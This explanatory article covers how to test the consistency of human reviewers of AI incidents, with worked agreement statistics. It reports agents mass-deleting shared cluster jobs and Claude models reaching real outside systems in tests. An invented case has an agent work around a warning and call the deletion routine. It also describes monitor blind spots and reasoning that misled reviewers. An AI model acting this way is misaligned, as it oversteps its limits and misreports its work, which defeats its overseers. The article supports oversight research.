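# Reliability of human safety reviewers for AI incidents when ground truth is scarce

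## What incident reviewers decide, and why the correct answer is often missing

Companies that build AI systems record what those systems do and pay people to check some of the records for incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits set for it. Most reviews start when an employee, a user or an AI monitor flags a transcript, log or report. An AI monitor is a model that reads other models' transcripts and flags the suspicious ones. A human reviewer then classifies the flagged case by type and severity, which largely determines who hears about it next and whether any activity stops.

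Developers can check a reviewer by comparing the reviewer's classifications with the correct labels, also called ground truth. A correct label is the classification a case would get if people knew all the relevant facts and applied the definitions properly. For AI incidents, developers often don't learn the correct label until months later, and sometimes they never do. They then have to judge reviewers by other means, mainly by whether separate reviews of the same case agree.

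### From flag to escalation

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, to clear stalled jobs from a shared computing cluster. The agent deletes several hundred jobs, some belonging to other teams, and describes the work in its last message as a routine clean-up.

A developer can learn of such an event in several ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules for the most capable models, lists automated monitoring, escalation by employees, user feedback, notices from regulators or the press, and review of activity on and off the platform. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe their monitoring of agents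 as offline, meaning that it examines a session after it ends. Anthropic has since built some monitors that block actions live. In the invented case, an AI monitor picks up the deletion, probably after the jobs are already gone.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its documentation for outside customers, states that a flag means an agent's actions need review and does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. Monitoring can also miss problems and flag legitimate work.

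Only a small share of flags reaches a person. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that its monitor on internal coding sessions produced about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries, plus about 20 full transcripts a week. Two months later, the company was running two monitors with a filter behind each, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. For the monitor that reads both prompts and responses, the filter discarded 95% of the flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Across both monitors, people read on the order of 50 trajectories a week, each the full sequence of steps an agent took on a task.

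The weekly number was still about 50 in August, judging by *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's next report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents at the end of that month. Those 50 readings are therefore probably drawn from more traffic than before.

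In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Over tens of millions of trajectories, the monitor had raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, and none at the highest severity level. Higher-severity cases were to reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted alerts and Anthropic counted transcripts that people read. The absence of alerts at the highest level also depends on how well the monitor rates severity, as well as on how the agents behaved.

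The pipeline drops some cases, including ones a developer would want to see. Anthropic describes two occasions on which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted jobs on a cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither surfaced through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk pathways. The invented deletion might well have been dropped at that stage too.

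When a case reaches a reviewer, they read the summary, then the transcript, and decide whether it is an incident, what kind it is (a plain mistake, a bad instruction from the engineer, an agent overriding limits it had been given) and how serious it is. OpenAI's internal response plan has procedures for deciding whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. Response teams then look for the root cause, scope and impact and try to contain the damage, and the company determines whether any law requires it to notify an authority.

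Anthropic's process looks less formal. Staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack and weigh several factors in deciding how much effort an investigation deserves. They are more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major observed problem, and less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but if a reviewer rates the deletion as minor, anyone is unlikely to gather the facts that could show the rating to be wrong.

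### Why correct labels are scarce

Harm can go undetected for months. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

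Before the January case came to light, the earliest known incident was from April. Members of Congress wrote in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar that, by Anthropic's account, the April incident went undetected for roughly three months. They also wrote that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anyone who wrote an answer key in June would have marked all of these runs as harmless.

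Some harm can't be identified from a single transcript. In 2025 work on monitoring, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The request looks the same whether the user is testing an interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a reviewer can see the difference only across many sessions.

Motive is even harder to judge. An incident's type and severity often depend on why the agent acted, which nobody can observe directly. A reviewer can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but this is an imperfect guide to motive. In July 2026 Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet in front of them was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, saying it should not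 have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The revised judgment came from slow, expensive work. Researchers reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also analysed the model's internal activations, which only "weakly suggested" a mismatch with its statements. Few flagged cases will get this much attention, and even this investigation left part of the question unanswered.

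Sometimes the evidence reviewers need does not exist. The August risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, describes another deletion of cluster jobs, by an agent running outside the monitoring system. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Some cases would remain unresolved even with complete facts, because the definitions don't settle them. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if it involves a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That threshold is clear for extreme cases but doesn't help reviewers classify an incident involving several hundred deleted jobs. OpenAI's internal response plan uses broader definitions, chosen to suit operational decisions, so an event can be an incident under the plan and still fall outside the reporting laws. Carlucci and colleagues found that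 researchers also use "loss of control" inconsistently. Some reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others apply it to temporary deviations from intended behaviour. They also found that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice defines the term fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

In the cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. The event did real damage and is an incident on any definition. But because none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, two careful reviewers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the model had overstepped its limits.

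The correct answer is also missing for cases that nobody flagged. In April 2026, Anthropic's broader monitor checked a 25% sample of the consequential tool calls from its most common agent setups, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. A configuration error caused a worse gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that switched off blocking for outside contractors also switched off the logging of flags, so for eleven months flagged traffic did not reach review. Anthropic later ran a model over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the miss rate of that search is unknown.

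Developers sometimes check unflagged material. Anthropic reports tens of hours of manual reading for its monitoring of training runs and scoring of automated tests. A substantial minority of that time went to transcripts chosen at random or by other methods that do not rely on a model's scores, and the readers did not find many important misses. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, but employees can report only what they notice. Random reading avoids that bias but is very inefficient when incidents are rare. If one trajectory in 100,000 contained a serious incident (a hypothetical rate), a team reading 50 random trajectories a week would take about 38 years, on average, to find one.

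### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent reviews of the same case give the same classification. Accuracy is the extent to which classifications match the correct labels. The two are easy to confuse, but reviewers can agree completely and both be wrong, as the invented deletion shows. Two reviewers separately read the transcript, see the agent's closing message about a routine clean-up, and enter "honest mistake, minor". Weeks later someone recovers the cluster's logs, which show that the agent had listed the owners of the jobs, met a warning not to touch the jobs, and worked around it.

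Two reviewers who rely on the same misleading text can make the same error, so their opinions are not independent. Carlucci and colleagues describe a pattern they call rationale-anchored review, in which a person who reads an agent's explanation before or alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They say being careful does not remove the effect, but they derived the pattern from public documents about code review and did not measure it in practice. Anthropic saw a similar error in software when it tested new offline monitors on its incident transcripts. The monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

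If one reviewer calls a case serious and the other calls it minor, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct label. Low reliability therefore rules out high accuracy for the reviewers as a group, but reviewers who agree may still be wrong.

Reliability includes both agreement between reviewers, where different people classify the same case the same way, and consistency over time, where one person classifies a case the same way in March and again in June without recognising it. A strict reviewer and a lenient one may each be consistent over time and still disagree every week. If a whole team slowly relaxes its standards, its members can go on agreeing with one another even though their answers change between March and June. There is some reason to expect standards to relax in this way. Anthropic observed that employees who approve an agent's commands before they run give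 weak protection, probably because they see almost nothing malicious and become less careful. Those employees are users, not incident reviewers, but incident reviewers also spend much of their time on false alarms.

Accuracy needs splitting up too, because missing a serious incident and raising a false alarm are different mistakes with different costs. Take ten invented cases, two of them truly serious, and two reviewers who give identical answers on all ten:

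| | Truly serious | Not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers answer "serious" | 1 | 1 |
| Both reviewers answer "not serious" | 1 | 7 |

The reviewers agree on all 10 cases and are right on 8. Sensitivity is the share of truly serious cases that a reviewer calls serious, here 1 of 2, or 0.50. Specificity is the share of the other cases that the reviewer does not call serious, here 7 of 8, or 0.875. Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that are truly serious, here 2 of 10, or 0.20. Filling in the table requires the correct labels, which developers tend to lack.

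All three numbers describe the cases that reached the reviewers, and the earlier stages of the pipeline determine which cases those are. The two deletions that Anthropic's filter dropped count against the pipeline's sensitivity but not any reviewer's, because no reviewer saw them. The filter also affects prevalence, because discarding mostly harmless flags raises the share of serious cases in the queue. Anthropic says it regularly updates its second-stage filters without evaluating the effect on recall (another word for sensitivity). The mix of cases reviewers see can therefore change from one month to the next even when the agents behave exactly as before.

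## Setting up a test of reviewer consistency

The mix of cases in a live review queue keeps changing, so a developer learns little about its reviewers by comparing their classifications from month to month. It needs a separate test that uses double review, where two or more reviewers classify the same case without seeing each other's answers. Agreement is fairly easy to calculate, but the result isn't useful if the test contains almost no serious incidents or if the reviewers all read the same verdict beforehand.

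### The unit of review and the rulebook

The people running the test first decide whether reviewers will classify single actions, whole sessions, or incidents with all their records. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop online, researchers classified whole trajectories. Each trajectory included the user's request and, for every step, the page the agent saw, its stated reasoning and its action. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Those incidents were timeouts, crashes and configuration errors rather than agent misbehavior, but safety reviewers could follow the same procedure.

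The unit of review affects the test's result. If one runaway agent leaves six transcripts and the test counts each separately, six agreements may reflect a single judgment. For an incident like the click farm, a single transcript is too small a unit, so reviewers need a file that combines the sessions.

The next step is to write the rulebook, which contains the definitions, decision rules and examples that reviewers apply. It needs a rule for cases that fit several categories. Ranganathan and colleagues, for example, chose whichever cause appeared earliest in the incident summary. A rule like this makes answers more consistent, but it also makes them depend partly on how the summary was written.

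Reviewers also need to know what to do when there is too little evidence to give a rating. In Waghmare and Sufi (2026), *Can You Undo It?*, a reviewer rated how far people can reverse the actions that AI agents take through software tools, and left two of 150 tools unrated for lack of evidence. If a form has no "cannot tell" option, reviewers have to guess, and if they all guess "minor" the test will record those guesses as agreement. Ratings in the same study differed partly because the definitions left room for different readings of whether it matters that an outsider saw the change, and of who has to be able to reverse it. A severity scale raises similar questions, such as whether a near miss counts as heavily as the harm it nearly caused.

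Reviewers don't need to classify what software can read from a log. *CAVEAT* automatically extracted facts such as which products the agent visited, and reserved human judgment for the agent's reasoning. An incident test could also fill in the number of deleted jobs and their owners automatically.

The design of the answer form can also influence reviewers' answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. The effect was small, and it did not clearly hurt overall accuracy, because these participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Still, if a form requires a written justification only for "serious", reviewers can avoid extra work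 by choosing "minor", so it seems safer to require equal effort for every answer.

Before the main test, a few people try the rulebook on a pilot set. At Microsoft, two raters independently labelled about 20% of the incidents using a draft rulebook, reconciled their disagreements and revised the rules. Pilot cases should stay out of the main test because the team has shaped the rules around them. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) describes the same problem with a keyword classifier. It matched the existing labels on 49 of 50 AI failures, but Bajaj had developed its patterns on those same 50 cases and so makes no claim about how it would do on new ones.

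### Drawing the sample

Suppose a developer has a queue of 1,000 flagged cases, of which 20 (2%) are truly serious. A random sample of 200 will contain four serious cases on average, with roughly a one-in-five chance of containing two or fewer. The reviewers could agree on 98% of the sample, and the developer would still know almost nothing about how they handle serious incidents.

The usual remedy is to oversample cases that look serious. The developer doesn't have the correct labels, but it can select cases using the monitor's severity score, an employee's report or a quick first reading. Suppose these signals flag 100 cases in the invented queue, including 15 of the 20 serious ones. The developer puts all 100 in the test and adds 100 chosen at random from the remaining 900.

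| Invented queue | Cases in queue | Truly serious | Cases in test | Weight | Reviewers disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious | 100 | 15 | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Other flagged cases | 900 | 5 | 100 | 9 | 5 |

The test now contains about 16 serious cases, four times as many as a random sample of the same size would, but it no longer resembles the queue. Reviewers disagreed on 25 of the 200 cases, or 12.5%, but half of the 200 come from the part of the queue where disagreement is most common. To estimate disagreement across the whole queue, the developer weights each case by the number of cases it represents, which is one for a suspected case and nine for any other. The weighted estimate is (20 × 1 + 5 × 9) / 1,000, or 6.5%. Both figures are useful, as long as nobody reports the 12.5% as the disagreement rate for ordinary work.

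Weighting removes the distortion but adds noise. There is about a 55% chance that the random 100 contain none of the five serious cases among the 900, and the developer would then conclude that its first-pass signals had caught every serious case. If the sample contains one, the weighted estimate is nine, not the true five. The test is therefore much more useful for studying how reviewers treat suspected incidents than for counting the incidents that the signals missed.

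Waghmare and Sufi faced the same problem with real data. Their registry had 536 tools on a five-level scale, with only 18 tools on one level and 31 on another. A simple random draw of 150 would have included about five tools from the first of these levels and nine from the second. They instead took all 49 tools from these two levels and roughly equal numbers from the other three.

The sample should also include some cases that nobody flagged. If every case was flagged, reviewers know that something looked suspicious, and the developer learns only how they behave after such a warning. Unflagged cases may be numerous. Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented AI failures as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, manual review or a complaint. The failures were mostly severe cases from court records, regulators and the press, so the proportion may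 be quite different among a developer's own incidents.

Thirty unflagged cases would be enough to stop reviewers from treating a case's presence in the test as evidence of an incident, but too few to estimate how often the monitor misses incidents. If none of the thirty were serious, the true rate among unflagged cases could still be close to 10%. Flags that an automated filter discarded are probably a better place to look for missed incidents than random traffic, since Anthropic's filter discarded both of the cluster deletions that its monitor had caught.

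### Assigning the cases

If five reviewers each read all 200 cases, the test takes 1,000 readings. Assigning two reviewers to each case reduces that to 400, or 80 per reviewer. If the developer assigns cases at random and spreads them evenly, each of the ten possible pairs of reviewers shares 20 cases. Only one or two of those will be serious, so the developer should pool the results from all pairs rather than rank the pairs.

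Having every reviewer read a common set of cases helps show whether one is stricter than the rest. If all five read the same 40 cases and pairs of reviewers split the other 160, the total rises to 520 readings. Anthropic's staff were reading about 50 trajectories a week, so at that pace the test would take more than ten weeks. A developer may do better to mix double-reviewed cases into the normal queue over several months, which would also make it harder for reviewers to notice the test and take unusual care.

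To measure consistency over time, the developer gives reviewers some of their own earlier cases again after a few months, ideally with names and dates changed. The same queue can include planted cases, which have a known answer, but the developer should score these separately because they test accuracy.

### Keeping the reviews independent

Two reviewers can work separately and still not give independent answers. In the *CAVEAT* study, one researcher annotated all 200 trajectories, a second reviewed the annotations, and the two discussed their disagreements. The second review can catch mistakes, but the second researcher starts from the first one's answers.

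Evidence from medicine suggests that this matters even to trained professionals. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which covers 1.1 million women at 43 centres, found that when the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. Hiding the first reader's decision slightly reduced recalls overall, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The trial sent every disagreement to arbitration, so a second reader who followed the first kept the case from the arbitrators. An incident reviewer who copies a colleague's "serious" rating could likewise keep a case from adjudication.

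The monitor's verdict is probably a bigger problem, because it is attached to nearly every case. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of tool-using agents, includes a template for the packet human reviewers receive, for instance when automated judges disagree. The packet lists each judge's label and confidence. These may well help a reviewer settle a dispute, but a consistency test should leave them out.

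Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing an AI's suggested labels changes the labels people apply. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme, with five people reading each quote. Without assistance, all five applied 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five applied 38% of them. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 against unassisted human labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions. A developer that shows reviewers the monitor's verdict and then grades the monitor on their answers would inflate its results in much the same way. The themes were subjective and the annotators were not specialists, so the effect on incident reviewers may be smaller.

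Reviewers can agree more without making more errors. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), AI suggestions raised agreement on ambiguous video from 0.62 to 0.67, and part of the gain may have come from annotators placing the boundaries between segments more consistently. But the researchers judged accuracy against the annotators' own consensus, so they couldn't detect an error that most annotators shared.

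Experience may protect reviewers from over-relying on automated output, but the evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. That comparison involved nine readers and 20 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning with AI, describes a mammography experiment with 27 radiologists in which a wrong suggestion cut correct ratings from 82% to 46% even among the very experienced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It would be unwise to assume that senior incident reviewers are immune.

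The agent's own account of its work is harder to deal with. The warning about rationale-anchored review comes from a hazard analysis, not an experiment, by Carlucci and colleagues, who work at Oxford, at SaferAI or independently. They mapped six functions involved in using a coding agent inside a company, such as generating code and monitoring the agent, and traced how the output of one feeds into another. Because the reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together, the team inferred that the explanation would shape what the reviewer expects to find. They used a language model to help suggest candidate patterns. They say only developers have the data that could show how strong the effect is.

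*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers some related evidence from three user studies. Participants who checked an agent's work through a list of steps with summaries in between missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that spelled out the agent's assumptions made participants faster at finding errors and more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. These results show that checking an agent's work is difficult, but they do not isolate the effect of the agent's explanation.

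Reviewers would lose evidence about motive if they never saw the agent's reasoning. A reasonable compromise is to have them classify the incident from the actions, tool outputs and logs, then classify it again after seeing the reasoning and any summary. A developer could also give the agent's account to a random half of the reviewers from the start, which is the experiment the hazard analysis lacks. Routine reviewers do begin with a summary, so answers given without one won't exactly match daily practice. Higher agreement among reviewers who read the summary may only mean that the same text persuaded them.

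### Keeping the original answers

Each reviewer should submit a classification, a confidence level and a short reason before discussing the case with anyone. The developer then locks these answers and stores them with the rulebook version and a list of what the reviewer saw. Adjudication produces a separate label and should not overwrite the original answers.

People's memory of how far they agreed is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), most students in a labelling exercise reported that their group had reached consensus, but the average chance-corrected agreement (agreement beyond what a stated model of chance would produce) across the 23 groups was only 0.62. Some students reported consensus even though they had calculated the statistic themselves.

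### Three published designs

The Microsoft incidents, Bajaj's failures and the tool registry show how much a test's design limits what its result can establish. In the table, kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| | Ranganathan and colleagues | Bajaj | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the comparison | 31 of 156 incidents | 20 of 50 AI failures | 148 of 536 tools |
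| What the later rater worked from | Revised rulebook | Class definitions and incident descriptions | AI-proposed ratings for 139 tools |
| Result | Kappa 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00) | Kappa 1.00, no interval | 75 matches with the draft registry, no kappa |

Ranganathan and colleagues have the most complete procedure. After the pilot, five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, and the team then relabelled a random six or so from each engineer's share. They calculated agreement before settling the remaining differences. The interval is wide because few cases were relabelled. Operational failures made up only 4% of the incidents, so the 31 relabelled cases probably included about one, and the result is very weak evidence about that category. The engineers' shares add up to roughly the whole set, which suggests that the comparison included some pilot cases. The paper does not state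 who assigned the new labels, so the figure may mix agreement between people with one person's consistency over time. The team classified causes, so the study gives no evidence about whether engineers agree on severity.

Bajaj took more care over blinding. An outside engineer, who received no worked examples and did not see or discuss Bajaj's labels, matched them on all 20 cases. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper that the study cites. The result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 83%, the lower end of a 95% interval, because two raters who agree at that rate would still match on 20 cases in a row about one time in 40. Both raters also worked from the same descriptions, and in one borderline case both followed the cause named in the material.

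In the registry study, the only reviewer was one of the two authors, who approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 rated tools. The paper describes this as an assisted review and claims no independent agreement, which seems right. Treating the approvals as independent ratings would have allowed it to report perfect agreement between person and machine on those 139 tools. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong because it missed that a tool could write its output to a file.

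None of these samples would be large enough to establish how reviewers handle rare, serious incidents. Even if, in the oversampled test of 200 invented cases, reviewers agreed on all 16 or so serious ones, their true agreement rate could still be only about 79%.

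## Choosing and calculating an agreement statistic

Once a developer has locked the reviewers' original answers, someone has to summarise how far the reviewers agree. Statisticians have proposed several measures, and the same answers can score 0.60 on one and 0.81 on another. Most of the difference comes from how much agreement each measure attributes to chance, and whether it counts "minor" versus "serious" as a smaller disagreement than "none" versus "serious".

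The calculations below use an invented test, separate from the oversampled one described earlier. It consists of 200 flagged cases drawn at random from a queue. Reviewers A and B each classify all 200 without seeing the other's answers.

| | B: none | B: minor | B: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 120 | 12 | 2 | 134 |
| A: minor | 14 | 32 | 4 | 50 |
| A: serious | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
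| Total | 135 | 49 | 16 | 200 |

The reviewers agreed on the 162 cases on the diagonal. Of the 38 disagreements, 35 were one level apart. In the other three, one reviewer saw a serious incident and the other saw none.

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases with matching answers, here 162 / 200, or 0.81. It works with any set of categories, and with more than two reviewers it can be averaged over pairs of reviewers. It does not account for agreement by chance.

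Percent agreement is easy to understand, so it belongs in any write-up. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, explains why it is a poor basis for comparing two tests. Reviewers who pick answers at random will match half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. Random answers also match more often when one category dominates. If two people each label 95% of items "statement" at random and the rest "request", they will agree on 90.5% of items on average.

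A developer could therefore raise its score by merging categories. If the invented form had offered only "serious" and "not serious", the same judgments would have produced 94% agreement.

### Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) to correct for this. With O for observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

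kappa = (O − E) / (1 − E)

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In Cohen's model of chance, each reviewer assigns labels at random in their own overall proportions. A answered "none" in 67% of cases and B in 67.5%, so both would answer "none" by chance in 0.67 × 0.675, or about 45.2%, of cases. The same calculation gives 0.25 × 0.245, or 6.1%, for "minor" and 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.6%, for "serious". These add up to an E of 0.520. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520), or 0.60.

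Cohen's kappa is meant for two fixed reviewers who both classify every case into unordered categories. It suits incident types reasonably well, but it loses information when used for severity, because it counts a disagreement between "none" and "minor" as much as one between "none" and "serious".

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by giving each kind of disagreement its own weight:

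weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement and chance disagreement are both average weights per case, with chance modeled as before. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the number of levels between the two answers, so one level counts 1 and two levels count 4. Observed disagreement in the table is (35 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 200, or 0.235. Given the reviewers' proportions, about 74.5 cases would be one level apart by chance and 21.5 would be two levels apart, so chance disagreement is (74.5 × 1 + 21.5 × 4) / 200, or 0.803. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.235 / 0.803, or 0.71.

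Squaring the distances between levels is a convention. If a disagreement of two levels counts only twice as much as a disagreement of one, weighted kappa falls to 0.65. A developer might decide that confusing "minor" with "serious" is three times as bad as confusing "none" with "minor", because that confusion could determine whether anyone stops the agent. With weights of 1, 3 and 4 for none–minor, minor–serious and none–serious, weighted kappa is 0.63. Any of these weightings is defensible, provided the developer picks the weights before looking at the answers and states them next to the result.

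### Larger teams and missing answers

Cohen's kappa does not fit a test in which five reviewers take cases in changing pairs, because its formula uses the label proportions of two fixed reviewers. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended kappa to tests where every case gets the same number of reviews, though not necessarily from the same people.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula, (O − E) / (1 − E), but calculates O and E differently. O is the share of reviewer pairs who agree on a case, averaged over all cases. If n people review a case and m of them choose a given category, the share for that case is the sum of m(m − 1) over all categories, divided by n(n − 1). When two of three reviewers answer "serious" and the third answers "minor", the share is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one in three. E, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of the squares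 of each category's share of all answers, pooled across reviewers. The two invented reviewers gave 400 answers in total, of which 269 were "none", 99 "minor" and 32 "serious". E is therefore 0.6725² + 0.2475² + 0.08², or 0.520, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60.

That matches Cohen's kappa because A and B used the categories in nearly the same proportions. The two measures differ more when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Suppose a strict reviewer calls 40 of 100 cases serious, and a lenient one calls only 10 serious, all of them among the 40. They agree on 70 cases. Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20. Cohen's is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own proportions instead of their pooled proportions, which gives a lower figure when the reviewers differ in strictness.

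Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled approach for testing reliability, because the aim is to learn how much the classifications would change if someone else made them. They also see a use for the other approach. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", their agreement deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. Similarly, an incident that both a strict and a lenient reviewer call serious probably deserves more attention than a kappa of 0.20 would suggest. If a developer lets one reviewer settle each case, however, a difference in strictness is a fault that should lower the score.

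Krippendorff's alpha also pools the answers, and it accepts more kinds of data than the other measures. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two answers to the same case. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two answers in the whole data set. For unordered categories, matching answers have a distance of 0 and all others a distance of 1. In the table, observed disagreement is 38 / 200, or 0.19. There are 400 × 399, or 159,600, ways to draw two of the 400 answers in order, and 269 × 268 + 99 × 98 + 32 × 31, or 82,786, of these draws match. Expected disagreement is therefore 1 − 82,786 / 159,600, or 0.481, and alpha is 1 − 0.19 / 0.481, or 0.605. This is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa (0.604)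 because the second answer is drawn from the 399 that remain, a correction that matters only in small tests.

Alpha works for any number of reviewers, and the number can vary from case to case. Fleiss' formula requires the same number for every case, so it wouldn't work if a developer had all five reviewers read a common set of 40 cases and pairs of them split the other 160. Alpha excludes cases with only one answer because there is no second answer to compare.

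If the developer treats "cannot tell" answers as missing, alpha excludes every case in which one reviewer found enough evidence for a rating and the other did not. Treating "cannot tell" as a separate category keeps those disagreements, but that category has no natural place on a severity scale. It seems best to treat the answers as missing when calculating agreement on severity, and to report separately how often reviewers chose "cannot tell" and whether they chose it for the same cases.

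For ordered categories, alpha needs a rule for how far apart two answers are, and the choice of rule can change the result a lot. Krippendorff gives an example with four observers and 12 items, in which seven of the 48 possible answers are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the categories are treated as unordered, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

The rule for ranks can give too little weight to disagreements about serious incidents. The distance between two neighbouring ranks is half the number of answers in them, and the formula squares it. In the invented table, the distance from "none" to "minor" is (269 + 99) / 2, or 184, and from "minor" to "serious" it is (99 + 32) / 2, or 65.5. After squaring, a disagreement between "minor" and "serious" counts about an eighth as much as one between "none" and "minor", because few cases are serious. Most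 safety teams would want something closer to the reverse. The choice hardly matters here, since alpha is 0.70 for ranks and 0.71 for evenly spaced levels, but rank distances could hide a team's confusion about serious cases. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* avoids the problem by letting users supply their own distances.

A developer with a panel also has to decide whether to measure the reliability of one reviewer or of the whole panel. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators gave grades from 0 to 4, and alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571. The reliability of the panel's average grade, measured with a related statistic for numerical scores, was 0.802. Averaging cancels out some individual quirks, so the higher figure applies to decisions based on the average, while the lower figure applies if one person classifies each flagged case in daily work.

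### Gwet's AC1

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every answer as a possible guess. In Gwet's model, reviewers classify most cases with certainty and guess on the rest, choosing each category equally often.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula, (O − E) / (1 − E), but calculates E differently. Nobody can observe which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the answers spread over the categories. If p is the pooled share of answers in a category and q is the number of categories, E is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by q − 1. In the invented table, that sum is 0.480, which is 72% of its maximum for three categories. Gwet takes this 72% as the probability that a guess was involved. Since guesses match one time in three,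 E is 0.72 / 3, or 0.24. AC1 is therefore (0.81 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or 0.75.

AC1 works with any number of reviewers and with unordered categories. A related measure, AC2, gives partial credit on ordered scales. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, lists both as able to handle missing answers.

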